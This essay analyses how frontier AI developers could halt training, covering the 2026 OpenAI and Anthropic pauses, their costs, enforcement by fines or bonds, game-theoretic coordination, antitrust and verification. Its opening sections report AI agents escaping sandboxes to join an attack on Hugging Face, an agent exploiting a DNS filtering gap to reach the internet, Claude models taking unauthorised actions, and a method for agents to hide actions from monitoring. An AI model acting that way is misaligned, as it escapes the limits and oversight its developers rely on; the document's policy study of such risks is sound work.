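| OpenAI, from late July | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking ability | RL on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned RL run | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and evaluations; work on products |
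| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models; some hacking tests | Several weeks, but longer for some RL | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Until 1 October, 11 days after the incident | ChatGPT and public access for developers |
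| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Access to current Claude models |

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and paused training later that month, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down, which was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. A threshold that OpenAI had set in advance therefore had some influence on the decision, although the decision did not involve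 a cumulative risk total.

The September pause was broader. An agent training on a search task found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, the internet's address book, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI would not restart the affected run and expected it might have to pause again.

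During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that the company announced this three weeks later. In a separate pilot review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

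Anthropic's first pause followed three incidents it disclosed in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) while it built a new monitoring system. Most RL had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause, but some tasks still needed manual review or a newer version of the monitor.

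When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks. Part of that pause had probably already happened when Anthropic made that statement, but outsiders could not have known.

Of the four, only the pretraining delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the next generation required better alignment and security "than we had at that time". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects.

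Nine months after dropping its 2023 pledge, Anthropic voluntarily chose to wait because its safeguards had fallen behind, which is close to what the pledge would have required. Anthropic will also decide for itself whether its progress by January is good enough to begin, though it has said it will extend the delay if not.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much the delay had set Anthropic back. One suspected Anthropic had just finished pretraining another generation and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a pretence. The Chinese business report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) describes similar doubts about OpenAI. Some people wondered whether companies might start citing safety as the reason for halting a training run that had simply gone badly.

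The pauses suggest, at least, that a frontier company can stop much of its training at short notice, keep its products running and start again weeks later. But these companies chose what to stop, when to stop and when to restart, under no outside limit. An exhausted allowance would be a harder test of a company's willingness to stop, because there might be no recent incident to alarm its staff and no flaw it could fix to end the halt.

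A pause also has to be used to reduce risk, because models in use keep adding to cumulative hazard while it lasts. In the example ledger, they would add 0.0004 over a six-week pause. The work done in that time would have to make the next training run about 7 percent less hazardous just to offset that increase.

### What a longer halt would cost

The direct costs so far have been small. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring will cost more over time, since it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power of the work it covers.

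A company can afford to halt training for a while because its customers keep paying. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In November it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

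A full stop that withdrew all of Anthropic's models would end nearly all of that revenue. If the company's costs stayed at their third-quarter level, $81 billion would cover them for about 14 months. The company could save on staff and electricity, but it would still owe money under long contracts for computing power.

InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts three of these contracts at about $145 billion in total. One, with SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By November, according to the same Fortune article, Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The two totals may not cover the same things, but the obligations seem to have grown quickly.

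At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the $895 billion in payments equals 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year. The company must therefore keep growing to pay its bills, and it probably expects much of that growth to come from better models. A capability freeze could leave it unable to pay even if it kept every current customer.

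Each contract a company signs makes sense if development continues, but together the contracts raise the cost of stopping. Amodei has said that he faces opposition from many trillions of dollars of capital when he proposes even slight restraint.

OpenAI depends on investors even more directly. 刘 reports that the company had $6.7 billion in revenue and a $12.3 billion operating loss in the second quarter. Stopping some training might reduce that loss at first, but investors are covering it because they expect more capable and profitable models later. Some were already disappointed that revenue had grown by only 18 percent since the first quarter.

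Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week pretraining delay. One day's trading can't show why, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. They would find a halt with no end date much harder to accept.

### Fines, liability and bonds

Existing fines are too small to enforce a long halt. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover equals 11 days' revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. If a company of that size had a 50 percent chance of paying such a fine for ignoring a halt, the expected cost would be about $1 billion. It would profit from ignoring any halt that cost more than $1 billion, unless it also lost a great deal of trust.

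New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026), which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit cumulative risk. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes a justification, so a similar law in 2023 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

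A government could deter violations by increasing the fine or the chance of catching them. If a company would gain $10 billion by training through a halt and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. If inspectors in its data centres raised the chance to 95 percent, a fine of just over $10.5 billion would be enough. However, a government that threatens a very large fine may not want to impose it later if that would bankrupt a company whose models its hospitals and armed forces use. A court order to stop the training run, with personal penalties for executives who disobey it, might be easier to enforce.

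A law could make a company liable for breaking a halt even if nobody was hurt. Securities law already helps a little, because investors can sue a listed company over false statements that affect its share price. Anthropic would therefore take a legal risk if it announced a fake pause. But the same law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

A company's directors might also worry that shareholders would sue them for halting. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns. This duty should make a costly halt easier to defend in court, though it does not require the directors to order one.

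Another option is a forfeitable bond, which a developer would deposit with a third party and lose if it trained beyond its allowance. American coal companies post similar bonds before they start mining and get them back once they have restored the land. A bond is more credible than a fine because the company has already handed over the money, so it can't escape the penalty by going bankrupt.

The bond has to grow with the company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to Fortune's report on its accounts. A bond worth a year's revenue at that rate would equal only one month's revenue a year later. The regulator could therefore set the bond as a share of current revenue and collect more every quarter.

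The rules would also have to specify who decides whether the developer forfeits its bond. If officials have to prove a violation, the developer can fight them for years. The bond could instead go to a fund for safety research unless inspectors certify, within 30 days after the allowance runs out, that training has stopped. The developer would then have a reason to let inspectors in quickly.

Timing matters for bonds as well as promises. A developer with most of its allowance left might agree to a large bond because it doesn't expect to lose it. The developer in the example ledger has already used 94 percent of its allowance and wants to train another generation, so it would resist such a bond.

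### Contracts that allow for a halt

A company can make its promise more credible by making it less expensive to keep. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX does this, perhaps by accident, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Payments from December 2026 onward total $37.5 billion, but if Anthropic gave notice at the start of a halt, it would have only about $3.75 billion left to pay.

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, can also use the exit clause. PitchBook estimates that moving its work elsewhere in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A clause written for halts would be safer, because it could suspend payments only when the halt authority ordered a stop and give neither company any other right to leave.

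Suppliers would charge for taking on this risk. If a supplier expected a 5 percent chance each year of a halt that suspended a full year's payments, it would want to charge about 5 percent more. On the SpaceX contract, that would be $750 million a year, and a company that refused to pay it would be counting on never having to halt.

Loan agreements need similar terms. If a halt cut a company's revenue and put it in default, its lenders could end up controlling the chips and perhaps the models, and they would have a strong reason to restart the models to get their money back. The agreements could postpone repayments during an ordered halt and bar anyone who took over the company from using its models until the halt authority allowed it.

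Contracts with customers could let the developer suspend a model on the halt authority's order without paying damages. Customers would then know in advance that they needed a fallback. Halts ordered by an authority are easier to write into contracts than voluntary ones, because customers will suspect that a company calling its own halt just wants to escape a bad deal.

### Rehearsals and pressure from staff

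Google has dealt with a small version of the flood plain problem. Its lock service, Chubby, failed so rarely that engineers on other teams built systems that could not run without it. The company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how the engineers responsible for Chubby began deliberately shutting it down when it had been more reliable than its target. Those outages exposed unsafe dependencies before they could build up.

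AI developers could likewise stop all frontier training for one week a year, losing about 2 percent of their training time. They could also move customers from models in use to a fallback for a few hours. These rehearsals would show customers and investors that halts really happen, and would reveal faults in the shutdown process. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed in September.

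OpenAI has already adopted a very small automatic halt. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A company loses little by stopping one task, so it has little reason to abandon this rule when it applies. It would face far more pressure to make an exception if the halt covered an entire generation of models.

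Employees can make it hard for a frontier company to break its promise, because it can't train a model without them. In summer 2026, more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter about slowing AI development. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with prompting the pauses. The hacks alone might have been enough.

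Staff are also well placed to notice a fake pause. More than 100 people changed jobs for Anthropic's pretraining delay, and many of them would know if the company had quietly started the run. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, and a halting rule could go further by paying anyone who reported a hidden training run and protecting employees who refused to work on one.

Employees often own shares, and may lose more from a long halt than from a broken promise. One remedy would be to defer part of executives' and senior researchers' pay for several years and cancel it if the company trained beyond its allowance.

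The letter's signatories asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary, rather than relying on their own influence over their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

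## Halting alone or only if others do

A company that halts when its allowance runs out may lose its lead to a less careful developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives this as the reason the company no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. Economists call this kind of situation a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to.

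One reply is that a lone halt still removes the risk from the developer that halts. In the example ledger, cancelling the next generation avoids a hazard of 0.0060, so the halt would raise total risk only if it increased the hazard from rivals by more than 0.0060. That could happen if rivals gained the developer's customers, investors and researchers and used them to build dangerous models sooner. But rivals might also slow down, since they would have fewer new ideas to copy and less reason to rush their testing. The collective-action argument shows that a lone halt can't make the world safe, but not that it makes the world more dangerous, which depends on who the rivals are.

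A halt may also lead other developers to halt. Amodei writes that he tries to spread good practices by asking new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that days after Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Hosting evaluators costs far less than forgoing a generation of models, though, so this is weak evidence about whether a rival would copy a halt.

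### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to continue or halt. Each company that continues adds r percentage points of catastrophe risk, and each point is a loss of 1 to each company, in any unit of value. Apart from this risk, a company that continues alone gains 3 from its lead, and one that halts alone loses 2. If both continue, each gains 1, and if both halt, neither gains or loses. Subtracting the losses from risk gives the following results.

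| | B continues | B halts |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | A gets 1 − 2r, B gets 1 − 2r | A gets 3 − r, B gets −2 − r |
| A halts | A gets −2 − r, B gets 3 − r | Both get 0 |

If B halts, A does better by halting too only if 0 > 3 − r, which means r > 3. If B continues, A does better by halting only if −2 − r > 1 − 2r, which also means r > 3. When r is below 3, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

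At r = 2, both companies therefore continue, and each ends up with −3. If each instead commits to halt provided the other makes the same commitment, both halt and get 0. Neither risks anything by making this commitment, because if the other refuses, both continue as before.

In the game, if A halts alone at r = 2, its result falls from −3 to −4, but B's rises from −3 to 1. The two companies together gain 3, and everyone else faces half the risk. A government could make halting alone worthwhile for A by paying it slightly more than 1, although it would be paying a company to stop endangering people.

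A conditional commitment helps only if both companies think the risk is high enough. For any r below 0.5, both do better by continuing together than by halting together. If A believes r is 2 and B believes it is 0.3, B will refuse A's offer and, from its own point of view, will be right to do so. Part of the problem is therefore disagreement about the danger, which no contract can resolve. B also counts only its own losses. A government that counted the public's too would want both companies to stop at a much lower level of risk.

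### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it added commitments in Appendix A of the policy that depend on its competitors. Two of them cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
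| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying development and deployment until it can |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

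The leader's commitment to halt ends when it loses its lead. By the earlier estimates, a rival six months behind would catch up in six to 12 months, so this halt would probably last less than a year. Anthropic would have time to finish safeguards that were nearly ready, but not to solve a problem that takes five years.

Anthropic's duty to match strong safety measures lapses if even one competitor falls short of the standard. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting it, the chance that all five would do so is only about 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

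Neither promise to delay covers a close race against competitors with weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic may be in that situation now. It has declared that it met the threshold for automated research, but it would be hard to find clear evidence that OpenAI and Google are far behind. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases, as it did when it delayed pretraining in November. Anthropic listed no changes to the competitor commitments when it updated the policy in late April and May.

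### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A clause in OpenAI's policy works in the opposite direction. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

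Under a cumulative allowance, if a company such as OpenAI loosened a safeguard because a competitor had done so, all of the added risk would still count against the allowance.

In a February 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) called security against the theft of models a collective-action problem, because one company's protections do much less good if others don't adopt them. The company's safety framework once stated that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The corresponding passage in the April 2026 version omits this condition but still states that the measures would protect society only if all relevant developers took them, a view that gives a company little reason to halt first.

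### Promises that wait for each other

Suppose every developer adopted Anthropic's promise to match competitors once all of them have strong safeguards. If none had strong safeguards, every developer could keep the promise without building any. Similarly, if two companies each promise to halt once the other has halted, they can keep their promises by halting together or by never halting.

OpenAI's clause makes the deadlock worse because a single careless release can trigger it, whereas Anthropic's duty to match applies only if everybody behaves well. With only these two clauses in force, standards could fall more easily than rise. Anthropic's upleveling promise is the exception, since one competitor can trigger it, but it doesn't require a halt.

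The solution is to make the halt depend on whether the other company has signed, not on whether it has halted. Each developer could promise to stop training on 1 March if every developer on a list has signed the same promise by 1 February. All of them become bound when the last one signs, so none has to commit before the others. The Paris Agreement on climate change similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined.

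If a developer's promise to halt depends on a fixed list of others also signing, the choice of list matters. Including every company that might matter lets any one of them block the halt, while including only those willing to sign may let a company left off take the lead. The promise could instead take effect once developers with, say, 80 percent of frontier computing power have signed, and lapse if an outsider comes within six months of the frontier.

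A company could also break the deadlock by halting first for a short, fixed period. It might stop training for 90 days and extend the halt only if others join. If nobody does, a company with a six-month lead would lose half of it.

A conditional commitment must also specify what a developer may do while it waits. If the developer in the ledger waited six months for a rival and trained its next generation in the meantime, it would add at least 0.0078 to its cumulative risk, more than twice its remaining allowance of 0.0033. In effect, its limit would apply only after its rival had agreed to one. A conditional halt to training is easier to defend if the developer must make its existing models safer regardless of what others do.

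### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether groups cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. They divided 400 people into groups of ten. Each person could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Members could propose targets and make non-binding pledges beforehand.

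Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, while others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, even when they were unsure how much it would cost them, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that did not know the threshold.

The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold, an equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If everyone else contributes their share, a member who holds back the last chip saves €1 and loses €15. With an uncertain threshold, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. A member who pays €1 for that chip gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 return. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone wants the others to contribute.

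By the same arithmetic, the extra chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of this range in a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the uncertainty was below a dividing line and almost always failed when it was above.

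AI developers' situation is closer to that of the groups that failed, because nobody knows how much capability would be too much and each training run adds only a little to the chance of disaster. An agreed allowance of 5 percent is a known limit, but crossing it would not itself trigger a disaster. Governments would have to impose a large, certain penalty for crossing it to make developers behave like the successful groups. They would also need risk estimates precise enough to show who had crossed it, and estimates uncertain by a factor of three are too imprecise for that.

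The stakes in these experiments were a few euros, and the players had no shareholders or armies. The results are better evidence about how incentives work than about how often real companies would cooperate.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. In March 1958, just after completing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop and called on the other two to do the same. They carried out their planned tests instead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn.

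In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The suspension would start on 31 October, when negotiations were due to begin. After two more Soviet tests in the first days of November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. The conditional offer succeeded within months, after the Soviet Union's earlier attempt to halt alone had failed.

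No agreement set out when the moratorium would end or what would count as preparing to break it. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made.

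A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had been getting ready while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume tests in the atmosphere. A halt on AI training carries the same danger, since a developer could use it to prepare a huge run.

The moratorium shows that bitter rivals can keep a conditional halt for years, even while treaty negotiations drag on. But each side could detect large explosions from a distance by the tremors and fallout they produced, and a training run produces neither.

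### Statements in favour of slowing down

Many people inside AI companies accept the collective-action argument. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI company employees' open letter mentioned earlier, now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, comments that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The letter calls for the tools for slowing down to be developed internationally, with American support, but doesn't ask any company to halt.

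Several signatories thought the statement could change what companies expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and he wants companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government gets involved. Common knowledge matters in the two-company game because a company is more likely to offer a conditional commitment if it expects the other to accept.

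On 12 September, the heads of the four largest developers came close to agreeing in public. Berkowitz recounts that Amodei published his essay on pacing at ten in the morning. Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed at half past twelve. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details needed work. All four endorsed a slower pace, but none named a date, a limit on training or a condition for stopping.

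### Whether antitrust law allows a joint halt

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a safety motive may not exempt them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that the law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

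Companies may copy each other's decisions as long as they decide independently. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training after incidents of their own, and those decisions are easy to defend. A written promise to halt if a named rival signs the same promise would break the deadlock, but it looks much more like an agreement and is therefore the option most exposed to a lawsuit.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. He is right about evaluators and safeguards, which each company can adopt alone, but a joint limit on training is harder to arrange without legal protection. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance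 from regulators.

A halt ordered by the government would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Without such an order, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce antitrust law, could explain in advance what kinds of coordination it would tolerate. Its chairman already helps lead the White House task force on AI, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Even with FTC guidance, private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers could still sue.

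### What the White House Accord binds

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its text, which carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company commits to four layers of control:

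1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any issues they identify.

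The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or requires it to stop, so a company could comply and still exceed any risk allowance. Each company promised to adopt the controls whether or not the law requires them, and none made its promise conditional on a rival's.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord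 only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord has since gained some deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October to report incidents. In December, the companies agreed to form their monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. But these pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

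The accord's auditors could still be useful for a later halt, because once they have access to a company's training records, they could also confirm that it has stopped training. They could therefore verify a commitment to halt only if others do, though the companies have not yet made one.

### Contacts between the United States and China

If an American halt depends on China, the two governments need a way to talk. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's escaped AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it can't confirm that anyone has stopped training.

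ABC News reports that, of the agreements that might follow, Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this slowdown to Cold War limits on missiles.

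That comparison makes the proposal look easier to verify than it is, because satellites could count missile silos but can't measure how fast an AI model is improving. According to Berkowitz, there was also no sign in September of a similar call in China to slow down. Of the three agreements, only the speed limit would resemble a conditional halt, and Amodei ranks it as the least feasible.

### Verifying a halt between rivals

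A company that has agreed to halt can still gain by continuing in secret. At r = 2, it would get 1 instead of 0, while its honest rival would get −4. Suppose the rival has a chance p of catching the violation early enough to resume its own training, which leaves both with 1 − 2r. Cheating then has an expected result of

(1 − p) × (3 − r) + p × (1 − 2r)

This is below zero, the result of honest halting, if p exceeds (3 − r) ÷ (2 + r).

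| Risk added by each company, r | Result for each if both continue | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | −0.2 | 92 percent |
| 1 point | −1 | 67 percent |
| 2 points | −3 | 25 percent |
| 3 points | −5 | 0 percent |

The more dangerous both companies believe AI to be, the less verification they need. If they put the risk at 0.6 points, about what the next generation in the ledger would add, verification has to be nearly perfect. Fines or a forfeited bond would lower the required chance of detection.

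The companies would first need a complete list of each other's large computing sites, because inspectors can't monitor a data centre they don't know about. They would then need evidence that nobody was using those sites for frontier training. Inspectors would use the monitoring methods in MIRI's draft agreement, and would also have to look for stockpiled training data and other preparations, a kind of activity the nuclear moratorium never covered.

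Rivals won't show each other their code, so a third party has to inspect it and reveal as little as possible. The inspector could report in one sentence whether a company is keeping the halt. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and rivals may not trust an auditor the company pays. Signatories could therefore be allowed to veto each other's auditors.

Inspections must also be frequent, because a rival that cheats late in a long halt can match the most capable pre-halt models within months. If inspectors came every three months and the honest company needed another three months to restart training, up to six months could pass between the start of the cheating and the restart. With monthly inspections, the delay would be at most four months.

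False alarms could end a halt that every company was observing. If inspectors checked two companies every month and wrongly reported a violation 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm within two years would be 38 percent. The agreement should therefore require a second inspection within days and let the accused company open its records before anyone resumes training.

Courts, whistleblowers and staff who change companies would all help to expose cheating among American companies. Detecting cheating between the United States and China would depend much more on inspectors. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water because negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests. A similar compromise on AI might limit the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can see, and leave training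 at existing sites for a later agreement.
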